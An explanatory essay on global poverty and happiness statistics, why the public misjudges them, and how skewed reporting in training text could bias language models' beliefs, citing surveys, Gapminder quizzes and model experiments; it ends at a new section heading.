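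Life evaluations leave out a lot about material conditions, which statisticians measure separately. To measure extreme poverty, the World Bank estimates how much people consume or earn per day and counts those below its international poverty line, currently $3.00. Three dollars exchanged for local currency buys more in Tajikistan than in the United States, so the Bank adjusts for price differences between countries using purchasing power parities (PPPs). The line therefore represents what $3.00 would have bought in the United States in 2021.

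The number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. Economic growth in East and South Asia caused much of the fall. The World Bank's *Extreme poverty* puts the share of humanity in extreme poverty at around 60% in 1950, and it is now about 10%.

Most of that progress happened some years ago. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) describes the global decline in extreme poverty as stalled, with the share of people affected no lower than in 2019. The Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless incomes grow faster. It blames the stall on slow growth, debt, the pandemic, conflict and extreme weather.

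Extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated in Sub-Saharan Africa. The Bank projects that 47.8% of the region's people will be below the line in 2026 and 47.1% in 2027, as Nairametrics' *World Bank projects Africa’s per capita GDP growth at 1.8%* (2026) reports. The number of poor people is still growing, because the population is growing faster than the share is falling. If the population grows by 2.5% in a year, roughly its recent pace, the number of poor people changes by a factor of

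1.025 × 47.1 / 47.8 ≈ 1.01

That is an increase of about 1%, even though the share fell. These figures can therefore be correctly cited to say either that poverty in the region is rising or that it is falling. In Nigeria both measures have worsened. The Bank estimates that the country's poverty rate rose from 56% in 2023 to 63% in 2025.

Until June 2025, the international poverty line was $2.15 a day at 2017 prices. *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025), an Our World in Data article reposted by bne IntelliNews, reports that raising the line to $3.00 added 125 million people to the count of those in extreme poverty. Nobody became poorer as a result, and inflation explains only part of the change. The article explains that estimates of extreme poverty depend on both the distribution of incomes and the threshold, and both changed at the same time.

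Several poorer countries had adopted more thorough surveys, which covered more kinds of food and spending and so recorded consumption that older surveys had missed. This made households in those countries look better off than before. The World Bank bases the international poverty line on the national lines of the poorest countries, and some of those had also gone up. The World Bank (2025) announced the new line together with new survey data, including important updates for India, and the switch to 2021 price comparisons.

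In an invented example that ignores price changes, an old survey records $2.40 per person per day for a family, which puts it above the $2.15 extreme poverty line. A better survey also counts the food the family eats at market stalls and records $2.80. The family now looks richer but counts as extremely poor, because the line has risen to $3.00. Worldwide, the higher line added more people to the count than the better surveys removed. A quiz or encyclopaedia article written before June 2025 may therefore contain a figure that was correct at the time but no longer matches the official one.

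Smaller revisions are common. In September 2025, the World Bank (2025) raised its estimate of the share of the world's people in extreme poverty in 2024 from 10.0% to 10.3%, in an update that included new data for Nigeria. The following March, the World Bank (2026) raised it again, to 10.4%. Together the revisions amount to more than 30 million people. The United Nations' *No poverty* puts the number in extreme poverty in 2026 at 826 million, 15 million more than the Bank's figure. The UN relies on the Bank's estimates, so the difference probably comes from using an earlier set. For most purposes, a guess of 800 million is as good as one of 830 million.

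Money is also an incomplete measure of poverty. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counts people who lack several basic things at once, such as adequate housing, electricity, schooling or clean water. Its count rose by 51.5 million to 1.2 billion this year, the first rise since the index began in 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). The UNDP attributes much of the rise to population growth, and it had new data for only 13 of 108 countries, so the rise is weak evidence of a reversal. In some countries, including Tajikistan, both the number and the share of people in this kind of poverty have fallen significantly.

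The record on survival is more clearly good. By United Nations estimates, about 93 of every 1,000 children born around 1990 died before the age of five. By 2023 the figure was about 37, which is still one child in 27. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 64 years in 1990 to about 73 in 2024, with a sharp dip during the pandemic. Many poor countries don't register every birth and death, so these figures also rely on surveys and models, but the improvement is far too large for missing records to explain.

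### Whether people use the scales alike

The most common objection to international happiness rankings is that a 7 might not mean the same thing in Mexico as in Japan. Some cultures may encourage modesty and others enthusiasm, and translations of "satisfied" differ slightly in meaning. Helliwell and colleagues accept some of this, suggesting that cultural differences in how people think about and report on their lives may partly explain why East Asian countries score slightly below what their equation predicts.

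An earlier edition of the World Happiness Report split each country's residents by birthplace and found that the country ranking for immigrants was essentially the same as for people born there. Some influence from the country of origin remained, and people who emigrate are not a random sample. The result is still difficult to explain if national scores mainly reflect cultural habits of answering, because immigrants would bring those habits with them, and the foreign-born in Finland would score like the people they left behind.

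The equation is some evidence that the ladder scores are meaningful, since arbitrary scores would not correlate so well with income and healthy life expectancy. The other four factors are weaker evidence because they come from the same respondents as the ladder scores, and a cheerful person may report both a good life and reliable friends. Helliwell and colleagues checked for this by randomly splitting each country's respondents and using one half's answers about friends, freedom and so on to explain the other half's ladder scores. The coefficients changed by less than 6%, which rules out individual mood as a major problem. It doesn't rule out a national habit of giving positive answers, because both halves would share it.

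Some researchers ask people to rate the life of an invented person as well as their own. If respondents in two countries put the same character on different steps, the researchers can estimate how differently they use the scale and adjust for it. Comparing a country with its own past is an easier way to avoid the problem, as long as people there still use the scale in the same way, so the trends above are more trustworthy than small gaps between countries ranked next to each other. A change in survey method can still distort a trend. In 2023 Gallup surveyed China over the web and used a mixture of methods in 26 other countries, and people may answer more frankly online than to an interviewer in person.

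### Whether adaptation makes answers too rosy

The economist Amartya Sen warned that people who live with hardship for a long time may lower their hopes to match, and then report being content with very little. If so, high satisfaction in a poor country would be evidence of resignation, and news reports about the country's problems might describe people's situation better than their own answers do.

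People surely adjust to their circumstances to some extent, but adjustment can't fully explain how they rate their lives. People in the poorest countries mostly give low scores, with averages of 3.25 in Sierra Leone and 3.28 in Malawi. Afghans have lived with war for decades, and their average is the lowest in the world, almost 2.7 points lower than in the 2013 report. Afghan women, whose freedoms are the most restricted, rate their lives at 1.26. If people adjusted fully to whatever happened to them, none of these scores would be so low.

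Adaptation can also make answers too gloomy. Family members who get electricity may be delighted for a year and then take it for granted, so their ratings return to where they were even though their lives are still better. People may also raise their idea of the best possible life when they see how others live, so their ratings would understate any improvement in their own lives.

South Asia may be an example. It was one of the two regions that drove the fall in extreme poverty, but it is the only region where the share of people thriving has not changed since 2007. More generally, Gallup found that the countries that improved most over the past decade on the UN's Human Development Index did not always have the largest gains in thriving. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and living standards. Changes in economic optimism, satisfaction with personal freedom and views of how well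 children are doing were much more closely related to thriving, although a happier population might also become more optimistic.

The high threshold for thriving may also hide some improvement. A labourer whose rating rises from 3 to 6 has gained a lot but still doesn't count as thriving. Or South Asians may be right that higher incomes haven't improved their lives as a whole very much. Unpaid debts, bad air or a lack of trustworthy officials could cancel the benefit. The survey answers don't settle which explanation is correct, but they show that one can't infer how people feel about their lives from their incomes, or the reverse. Death rates are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's expectations.

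### Whether the poverty line is too low

Critics say the international poverty line makes the world look better than it is, because people above it can still go hungry. The anthropologist Jason Hickel has argued that a line of about $7.40 a day, at 2011 prices, is closer to what people need for decent nutrition and a normal lifespan. He pointed out in 2019 that the number of people below that line had grown since 1981, to more than four billion. In 2006, the economist Lant Pritchett proposed an additional line of $10 a day, arguing that no rich country would consider someone living just above the lowest line to have escaped poverty.

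Robert Allen, an economic historian, objected to the method. The World Bank's price comparisons reflect the things that whole populations buy, while very poor people spend most of their money on a few basic foods. In 2017 he proposed working out the cheapest adequate diet at local prices instead. If *p* is the price of each food and *q* the quantity eaten, the task is to

minimise the sum of *p* × *q*, while meeting every nutritional requirement

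Allen then added the cost of housing, fuel and clothing suited to the climate. His poverty estimates were much higher than the Bank's, especially in Asia.

Martin Ravallion, who helped create the World Bank's original dollar-a-day poverty line, defended a low line as deliberately frugal. Because it reflects what the poorest countries regard as poverty, almost everyone can agree that people below it are poor, and it keeps attention on the worst off. The Bank still takes this view. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, concedes that $3 a day may seem low but replies that many households still fall below it. The Bank also publishes counts at $4.20 and $8.30 a day. In 2026, 3.7 billion people, nearly half the world, are below the $8.30 line.

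Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, has pointed out in reply to Hickel that the share of people in poverty has fallen whichever line one uses. Hickel accepts that the share below $7.40 has fallen, though much less than the share below the Bank's line. Roser does not think that people above the lowest line are well off, and has suggested adding a line of around $30 a day, close to the standards of rich countries. Their remaining disagreement is partly about whether to count people or percentages, and partly about the distant past. Household surveys are scarce before 1981, and Hickel argues that estimates for earlier periods leave out what people obtained from shared land and forests. Allen's objection applies wherever the line is set, because it concerns which prices to use.

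The choice of poverty line matters more for judging whether someone is too pessimistic about how many people are poor than about the long-run trend. The claim that half the world is poor is badly wrong at $3.00 a day but about right at $8.30, while the claim that a larger share of people are poor now than in 1990 is wrong at either line.

Many people still live badly, even if news readers are too pessimistic about how most people live. A woman whose income rises from $2.90 to $3.10 a day is no longer counted as extremely poor, but she has only 20 cents more a day to spend. About seven in ten adults are not thriving by Gallup's definition, and more than a third said they had worried for much of the previous day.

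### The figures in brief

| Claim | Best current figure | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the typical country, people place themselves slightly above the middle of the ladder | 5.9 out of 10 in 2024 | Gallup | People in different cultures may use the scale differently |
| Most people call themselves happy | More than four in five, 2017–2022 | World Values Survey | Some countries did not take part, and respondents may want to please interviewers |
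| Life evaluations have risen in more countries than they have fallen | 79 up and 41 down since 2006–2010 | Helliwell and colleagues | This counts countries, whatever their population |
| Worry is more common than it was | 38% in 2025, up 8 points since 2006 | Gallup | The causes are unclear, and other measures of well-being have improved |
| Extreme poverty is far below its 1990 level | 811 million people in 2026, down from about 2.3 billion | World Bank | Recent surveys are missing for some countries, and the line is low |
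| Nearly half the world lives on less than $8.30 a day | 3.7 billion people in 2026 | World Bank | The choice of line is a matter of judgement |
| Far fewer children die young | About 37 deaths before age five per 1,000 births in 2023, down from 93 in 1990 | United Nations | Many poor countries have incomplete records |

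## How people misjudge the state of the world

Surveys and official statistics show fairly clearly how people live, but few people look at them. When pollsters ask the public to guess the figures, the guesses are usually too gloomy. These errors are a useful baseline for language models, since a model no more accurate than the average person would often be wrong.

### A quiz that people fail

In the best-known test, Gapminder (2017) asked about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries 12 questions about global development. Two polling companies, Ipsos MORI and Novus, ran the survey through online panels and weighted the answers to match each country's population. Every question had three options, so random guessing would give four right answers on average, but respondents averaged 2.2. Only 10% of people got more than four right, and 15% got none.

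Gapminder likes to say that chimpanzees picking marked bananas would have done better. The comparison separates ignorance from false belief. People who know nothing about a subject and have no opinion on it spread their answers across the options and get about a third right. To do much worse than that, they have to favour particular wrong answers. The chance that a random guesser misses all 12 questions is

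(2/3)¹² ≈ 0.008

That is less than 1%, about a twentieth of the share who did so. By the same arithmetic, about 37% of random guessers would get five or more right. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the low score, because respondents who clicked without reading would mostly have pulled the average towards four.

One question was whether 20%, 40% or 60% of girls in low-income countries finish primary school. The true figure was 65.4% in 2018, so 60% is the right answer. According to Ipsos' *Mind the Gap* (2017), which covers 12 of the 14 countries, only 7% of people chose it, while a third chose 40% and six in ten chose 20%. Random guessing would have split the answers about evenly, and unsure people playing safe would probably have chosen 40%. The large share choosing 20% suggests that most people really did think few of these girls finish school. Treated as literal estimates, the answers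 average about 29%, less than half the true figure.

Gapminder points out that 20% would have been closest to the truth in 1972 and 40% in the early 2000s. It suggests that people picture countries such as Afghanistan and South Sudan, where fewer than 20% of girls finish primary school, although only 2% of the world's girls live there. In Rwanda, which has also had a lot of bad press, 94% of girls finish. However, the question is about low-income countries, and countries such as Afghanistan and South Sudan account for more than 2% of the girls in that group.

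Other questions give weaker evidence of false belief. These are results for six of the 12, from the same Ipsos survey:

| Question | Right answer | Chose it | Chose the gloomiest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| How has the share of people in extreme poverty changed in 20 years? | Almost halved | 7% | 61% (almost doubled) |
| How many girls in low-income countries finish primary school? | 60% | 7% | 60% (20%) |
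| How have yearly deaths from natural disasters changed in 100 years? | Fell to less than half | 9% | 48% (more than doubled) |
| How many one-year-olds are vaccinated against some disease? | 80% | 13% | 42% (20%) |
| How many people have some access to electricity? | 80% | 21% | 21% (20%) |
| What is life expectancy worldwide? | 70 years | 38% | 17% (50 years) |

On the electricity question, as many people chose the highest option as the lowest, and 58% chose the middle option, which was 50%. People with no idea might well answer that way, so the below-chance score could mostly reflect caution. On life expectancy, people did slightly better than chance.

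The design also makes it hard to tell whether people tend toward pessimism or optimism. In eight of the 12 questions the right answer is the most optimistic option, so any wrong answer to these is too pessimistic. The question about where most of the world's people live is a better test, because the right answer, middle-income countries, lies between the other two. On that question 71% chose low-income countries and 3% chose high-income countries, so nearly all the errors made the world look poorer than it is.

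### How Gapminder chooses its questions

Gapminder says it asks the public thousands of questions, checks the answers against reliable data, and picks out the subjects on which people are most wrong. This is a sensible way to find out what to teach, but a score on those subjects can't measure how much people know about the world in general. Even if people did as well as chance on average across a thousand subjects, they would still score terribly on the dozen with the worst results.

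The 2017 survey also had a thirteenth question, which asked whether climate experts expect the world to get warmer. Gapminder left it out of the score because 87% of people got it right. Including it would have raised the average to about 3.1 out of 13, compared with 4.3 for random guessing. Gapminder has since quizzed chatbots, which can outscore people more easily on questions chosen because people get them wrong.

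This objection applies more to the total score than to the individual answers. With 10,000 respondents, sampling error cannot explain the gap between a third and 7%. And whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen is too basic a question to have been picked just to make people look ignorant.

Critics have also accused Gapminder of favouring indicators that have improved. The quiz opens *Factfulness* (2018), a bestseller by Gapminder's co-founder Hans Rosling with Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund. In *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling* (Quillette, 2018), Christian Berggren welcomed the book's account of falling poverty but complained that it has many graphs of bad things in decline and none of bad things on the rise. It shows the declines in oil spills and hunger but not the increases in ocean plastic and obesity.

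Frank Götmark writes for The Overpopulation Project, a group that campaigns about population growth. He objected most to a question on whether tigers, giant pandas and black rhinos had become more critically endangered since 1996. The right answer is that none had. He called the question deceptive, because these three species get extra protection and thousands of others are also threatened. He also counted only two environmental questions among the 13.

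*Can the book "Factfulness" be improved?*, from The Overpopulation Project, proposes alternatives to the book's questions. One is how far populations of wild vertebrates declined on average between 1970 and 2012, with options of 18%, 38% and 58%. The correct answer is 58%. Another is about the share of fish stocks that were overexploited or had collapsed, which rose from around 1% in 1950 to 34% in 2010.

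Ola Rosling replied in the comments that he welcomed the suggestions and would start testing them on the public right away. He said he wanted to raise awareness of any large global fact that people had neglected, whether good or bad. He also noticed that the right answer to the fish question was the highest option, so people who thought the true figure was even higher could not show it. The same criticism applies in reverse to the eight questions in his own quiz where the right answer is the most cheerful one.

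Gapminder's later tests include bad news. *The Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* had 18 questions, some of them about fossil fuels, plastic, ocean warming and threatened species. People got 3.2 right on average, while random guessing would get 6. That is about 18% correct, the same as in 2017, so people did no better on a test with more questions about the environment.

In an online Gapminder test, 75% of people are wrong about the decline in wild vertebrates and 70% about the growing use of raw materials. Random guessing among the three options would produce 67% wrong answers, so people seem mostly uninformed about these trends rather than badly misled. By contrast, 93% are wrong about what share of people live in low-income countries, and 84% about deaths from natural disasters. Questions about good news don't always produce more errors, though, since the figure for child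 vaccination is also 70%.

People underestimate some environmental problems. Ipsos (2019) asked Americans how many of the 20 hottest years on record had come in the past 22 years. The average guess was 14, but the correct answer was all 20, so this question has the same flaw as the fish question: no one could have guessed too high. A question on plastic allowed errors in both directions. Britons guessed that 49% of all plastic waste was still in the environment, in landfill or as litter, when the true figure was 79%, according to Circular's *Study reveals public’s misperceptions on environmental issues*. The clearest evidence that people are too pessimistic concerns their views of how other people live.

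### Other people's happiness and honesty

A perception gap is the difference between what people report about themselves and what others believe about them. In late 2016 Ipsos asked people in 40 countries to guess how many of their compatriots had told the World Values Survey that they were very or rather happy. The South African site htxt reported that Ipsos conducted 27,250 interviews and that people in all 40 countries guessed too low.

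The gap between how many people said they were happy and how many their compatriots guessed would say so was largest in Asia. Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* (2017) reports that South Koreans guessed 24%, when the actual figure was 90%. The highest average guess anywhere was 60%, in Canada and Norway, which was still below the lowest actual figure among the countries charted, Hungary's 69%. Americans guessed 50%, against an actual 90%, according to Mother Jones' *Are We Too Pessimistic About Happiness?* (2019).

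Exaggeration by people interviewed about their own happiness does not easily explain why guesses about others' happiness fall below the survey results. Guessers were asked what others had told the survey, so any who suspected exaggeration should have allowed for it. Our World in Data adds that people would have to misreport their own happiness routinely while assuming that nobody else did.

People may also misjudge percentages because they guess near the middle when they are unsure, which makes their estimates too low for large shares and too high for small ones. The World Economic Forum's *Most people around the world are overly pessimistic* (2017) describes a 2017 Ipsos survey in which Danes put the teenage birth rate at 8% when it was 0.4%. Guessing near the middle could explain much of the American error about happiness, but not the South Korean one, because the South Koreans' guess of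 24% is well below the middle.

The same survey found a similar gap for health, and this time the guesses and the self-reports came from the same people. South Koreans guessed that 39% of their compatriots would call their health good or very good, but 80% did. People underestimated this share in every country surveyed except Japan, the Philippines and Peru.

Besides using self-reports, researchers can compare what people expect of strangers with what strangers do, for example by losing wallets on purpose. *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, reviews several such experiments. In Toronto, survey answers implied that strangers would return 23% of lost wallets, but strangers returned more than 80%. A researcher dropped 200 wallets in 20 North American cities, and finders returned two-thirds of them, double the rate that Americans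 expected.

The largest experiment covered 40 countries and more than 17,000 wallets, and the return rate was 1.8 times what people expected. People returned 51% of the wallets that contained money and 40% of those that did not. The researchers handed the wallets in at institutions instead of leaving them in the street. An employee at a front desk may feel more obliged to find the owner than a passer-by would, so the results are only a loose guide to what "a stranger" would do.

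People underestimated their chances of getting a lost wallet back in almost all of the 40 countries, but they were better at judging which countries return more wallets. Expected and actual return rates had a correlation of 0.62.

### Why people are too gloomy

Gapminder blames people's misconceptions about the world on pessimism fed by relentlessly negative news and on stereotypes that were accurate decades ago. It says it does not know exactly where all the misconceptions come from.

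News is a plausible cause because the improvements people miss are mostly slow ones, which daily reporting leaves out. Gapminder notes that people on the left and the right share the same distorted picture even though they watch different channels. That might be because every channel leaves out the same slow changes, or because the news matters less than Gapminder thinks. Comparing people who follow the news closely with people who avoid it would be a better test, but the quiz results do not include that comparison.

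Roschier's *Rethinking the world by moving from drama to data* (2025) reports on a talk in which Ola Rosling also blamed outdated knowledge from school. This is consistent with the answers to the question about girls, since the wrong answers used to be right. Someone who learned about poor countries in the 1970s and never checked again would choose 20%. But outdated knowledge can't explain why 61% of people said that extreme poverty had almost doubled, since people relying on what they learned at school should have said that it had stayed about the same. It is also unlikely to explain why South Koreans think their neighbours are miserable.

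Our World in Data favors a broader explanation: people tend to be positive about themselves and negative about people they don't know. They can be hopeful about their own future while despairing about their country's. They also judge their friends' happiness fairly well, so their errors seem to be about strangers. This explanation fits the gaps in happiness and health, but it describes the pattern more than it identifies a cause.

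For *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less honest, kind or decent. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Results were similar in 59 other countries.

If people behaved worse than they used to, reports of current behaviour should have worsened over time. Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions of this kind, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. About 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020, and the answers barely changed. In laboratory games, the cooperation rate rose by about ten percentage points between 1956 and 2017, but people paid for accurate guesses thought it had fallen by about ten, according to PsyPost's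 *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023).

Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that two biases together produce the illusion that people have become worse. People see and hear more bad than good about strangers, partly through the media, and bad memories fade faster than good ones. Suppose someone hears of six unkind acts and four kind ones each year. Twenty years later, she has forgotten half of the unkind acts from the first year but remembers all the kind ones. Kind acts make up 40% of what she hears about now but 57% of what she remembers from that first year, so people seem to have become worse even though nothing has changed.

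The theory predicts that the illusion should weaken or disappear when people think about those they know personally, because they hear plenty of good about them. The same should happen when they think about times before they were born, because they have no memories of those times. Two online studies of Americans found both patterns. In one, 283 participants rated people in general as less kind and honest in 2020 than in 2005, but thought the individuals they had known throughout those years had improved. In the other, 387 participants saw a decline that began around the time they were born, and no clear change in the 40 years before that.

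These results support the theory but do not prove it. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that the two studies do not show what causes the illusion. People may think well of their friends for many reasons, including loyalty. The studies varied which people and which period participants rated, but not how much bad news participants had seen.

No study described here randomly assigned people to follow more or less news, or to learn from newer textbooks, and then tested their beliefs about the world. The Upworthy experiments are causal evidence about clicks, but they did not measure what readers came to believe. The wallet experiments show how strangers behave, but not why people expect them to behave worse.

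Better information may help. Gapminder (2017) reported that the share of Swedes who answered a vaccination question correctly had risen from 8% in an earlier survey to 27%, and wondered whether its own work was responsible. But it had no comparison group, and in the Ipsos survey that summer 21% of Swedes answered correctly, still below chance.

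## How a skewed record could become a skewed belief in a model

Researchers can control the text a language model learns from more easily than they can control how much bad news a person reads over a lifetime. Several teams have changed the claims in that text, or their frequency, and compared the models' answers. Their experiments concern subjects such as arithmetic, self-esteem and the behaviour of AI systems, so they provide only indirect evidence about models' beliefs about human well-being.

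### What people bother to write down

The term "reporting bias", as used here, comes from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). At the time, designers of programs that collected general knowledge from huge amounts of text often assumed that whatever people mention frequently is common in life. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time".

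Crashes allow a better comparison, because there are figures for how many happened. The last column divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Someone who judged by mentions alone would think that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles. The last column is rough, because some of the mentions must be about other countries, other years or films. But such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

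Reporting bias sometimes favours good events. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out whatever their readers can work out for themselves. They also suggest that people write about what interests or matters to them, so they mention a pencil's colour when it is blue but not when it is yellow.

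### A formula for the skew

Suppose that a share *p* of people live well, and that writers describe each bad life *r* times as often as each good one. The share of accounts that describe a good life is then

share in text = *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 70 live well and 30 live badly, so *p* is 0.70. The local newspaper prints one article about each good life and three about each bad one, so *r* is 3. It therefore prints 70 articles about good lives and 90 about bad ones, which means about 44% of its articles describe a good life. A reader who took the articles as a fair sample of the village would conclude that most people there live badly.

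Someone who knows *r* can work backwards. If *q* is the share in text, then

*p* = *rq* / (1 − *q* + *rq*)

Putting in *q* = 0.4375 and *r* = 3 gives back 0.70, but the answer depends heavily on *r*. A reader who thought *r* was 2 would estimate that 61% of the village lives well, and one who thought it was 5 would estimate 80%. One can calculate something like *r* for crashes from records, but there is no comparable figure for human lives as a whole, partly because people disagree about which lives count as good.

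In Tajikistan, 1,060 of 1,200 survey respondents placed themselves on the satisfied side of the scale. Under the formula, writers would have to describe each of the other 140 lives between seven and eight times as often as each satisfied life before good and bad accounts of the 1,200 people were equally common.

Trends behave differently from levels:

| Situation | *p* | *r* | Share in text |
|---|---|---|---|
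| At the start | 70% | 3 | 43.8% |
| Lives improve and coverage habits stay the same | 75% | 3 | 50.0% |
| Lives improve and bad lives get more coverage | 75% | 4 | 42.9% |

As long as *r* is constant, the share in text rises whenever *p* rises. A reader would get the direction of change right and its size nearly right, but would be wrong about the level. If *r* rises enough, the text gets gloomier even as life gets better. In this example, that happens if *r* rises above about 3.9. The increase in negativity that Rozado and colleagues measured in US headlines could reflect a rise in *r* or worse events.

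*r* can also differ between places, which can make a worse-off country rank above a better-off one. In a country where 80% of people live well and *r* is 6, only 40% of accounts describe a good life. In a country where 60% live well and *r* is 1.5, 50% of accounts do.

Something like this may have happened with press freedom. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with an index based on expert assessments. All six models rated most countries below their index scores. The average gap ranged from about 6 points out of 100 for DeepSeek to about 17 for ChatGPT. Across the six models, the gap widened by about 2.5 points for every additional 10 points of press freedom.

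Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries can publish plenty of criticism of their own governments, while authoritarian governments suppress it. In the formula, *r* would then be highest where the press is freest. But they did not examine any training text, and a model that avoided high scores would also make its largest errors in the freest countries. Not all the ratings were too low, either, since DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index.

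### Whether models copy the frequencies in text

A model's beliefs would follow the formula exactly only if the model treated how often people mention something as how often it happens. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) looked for this in medicine. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They then measured the probability that models trained only on The Pile gave to sentences such as one saying that patients with a certain disease are usually women. They also had official US figures for 15 of the diseases.

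The models' rankings of the groups did not correlate with the official figures. They usually agreed better with the counts in The Pile, especially for gender. But the agreement was often poor for race, and for gender it weakened as the models got larger. The rankings were therefore inaccurate, but they did not simply reproduce the patterns in the training text. The counts were also imperfect, since they could include "white" in "white blood cells".

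This kind of correlation can't show that the text caused the answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a more direct test, which gave models extra training on 40 sentences about each of a set of people. The experimenters varied only how often each person appeared with particular keywords. In all nine runs, more exposure to a pairing made the model favour it more. The average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so the same skew in text may produce very different errors in different systems.

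A model's size also seems to affect whether it picks up a skew from its training text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) proposed that models inherit reporting bias about colour. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, presumably because readers already know that bananas are yellow. RoBERTa, an early and fairly small language model, ranked green as the most likely colour for most bananas.

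Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and 521 objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). Choosing the colour that books mention most often with an object gives the right answer 36% of the time, and small models did about the same. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 65% right after seeing five examples. For things with one typical colour, such as carrots, it got 81% right, compared with 44% for the book counts. The largest models' answers also correlated more closely with people's judgements than with the book counts.

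A model trained only on text can therefore partly correct for the habits of the people who wrote it. Colour is an easy case, however, because nobody has a motive to mislead readers about the usual colour of bananas. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more cautiously, from earlier tests of world knowledge, that models overcome reporting bias only to some extent. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so these results may understate how well current ones do.

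### How a model could correct for the skew

Models learn from survey reports as well as from news. One sentence reporting a survey of 1,200 people carries more information about a country than many stories about individual families, and a model that has learned the survey result doesn't have to infer it from the stories. A model has a good chance of learning the share of the world's people in extreme poverty directly, because many articles and textbooks give that figure, but less chance of learning how satisfied people are in one district of Niger.

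Accounts of things going wrong also contain information about ordinary life. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of someone who complains of not having slept for days, which implies that people usually sleep every day. Similarly, if a villager writes that the pump has broken again and the children now have to walk to the river, this implies that the children don't usually have to. A model that picks up such implications could learn a lot about normal life from complaints.

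A model could also learn that news is selective. To predict text well, it has to continue a crime report differently from a census table, even when both are about the same town. A question worded like a survey report might then lead it to rely on what it learned from surveys. Liu and colleagues offer a related possible explanation for their results on colour. Writers mention green bananas without claiming that *most* bananas are green, so a model that has learned how people use "most" could give the right answer. Similarly, reports of hunger in Niger rarely claim that most people there are hungry.

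A model that can make these corrections may not always make them. If its training text contains a survey result and many gloomier claims that contradict it, which view the model adopts could depend on how consistent each side is.

### Correct answers against consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied how models handle contradictory text. The work was based on the idea that training a model to predict text resembles compressing the text. A correct rule is compact because a model can store it once and apply it to every problem, whereas random errors must be stored one at a time. A false rule can be just as compact, so compression would not lead a model to favour the truth over a consistent error.

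Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another they all followed one false rule for that type of problem. The test compares the probability *P* that a model gives the correct answer with the total it gives to every wrong answer the error generator could produce:

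share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each wrong answer))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%. Adding up the probabilities of the wrong answers is important because comparing the correct answer with just one of them can be misleading. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any one wrong answer but only as likely as all of them combined.

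In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct answers got a share of 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule. The second figure was 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on these problems. In a related set-up, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the shares were about 55–57% with random errors and about 50% with the consistent false rule.

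The frequency of consistent errors had a large effect. The model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

The predictability of the errors also mattered. In one experiment with the larger models, the false answer depended on a single visible digit in the problem, so a model could learn which error to expect. The correct share fell to 43–45%. Even then, at the model size for which Krestnikov reports the comparison, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the false answer the rule produced. It is unclear whether the models moved towards the false system or only became less sure of the correct one.

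Krestnikov has withdrawn the original explanation, that models prefer truth because it compresses better. The experiment meant to prove it compared correct answers with one wrong answer at a time. Going from one false rule to two raised the score on that comparison from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%. In an exception to the main result, one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, lost slightly to the correct answers. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

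Wrong sums are more like an explicit false claim repeated in similar words on many pages, for example that extreme poverty has almost doubled, than like news stories about bad lives, which are mostly true. These results suggest that training alone may not filter out such a claim, and that a model could come to favour it if it appeared more often than the correct one. They also suggest that a model might modestly favour an accurate statistic over wrong guesses that all disagree with one another. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for consistent errors. Krestnikov changed the names in half the text by a fixed rule, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models did not favour the originals. But all these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those.

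### Beliefs learned from everyday reactions

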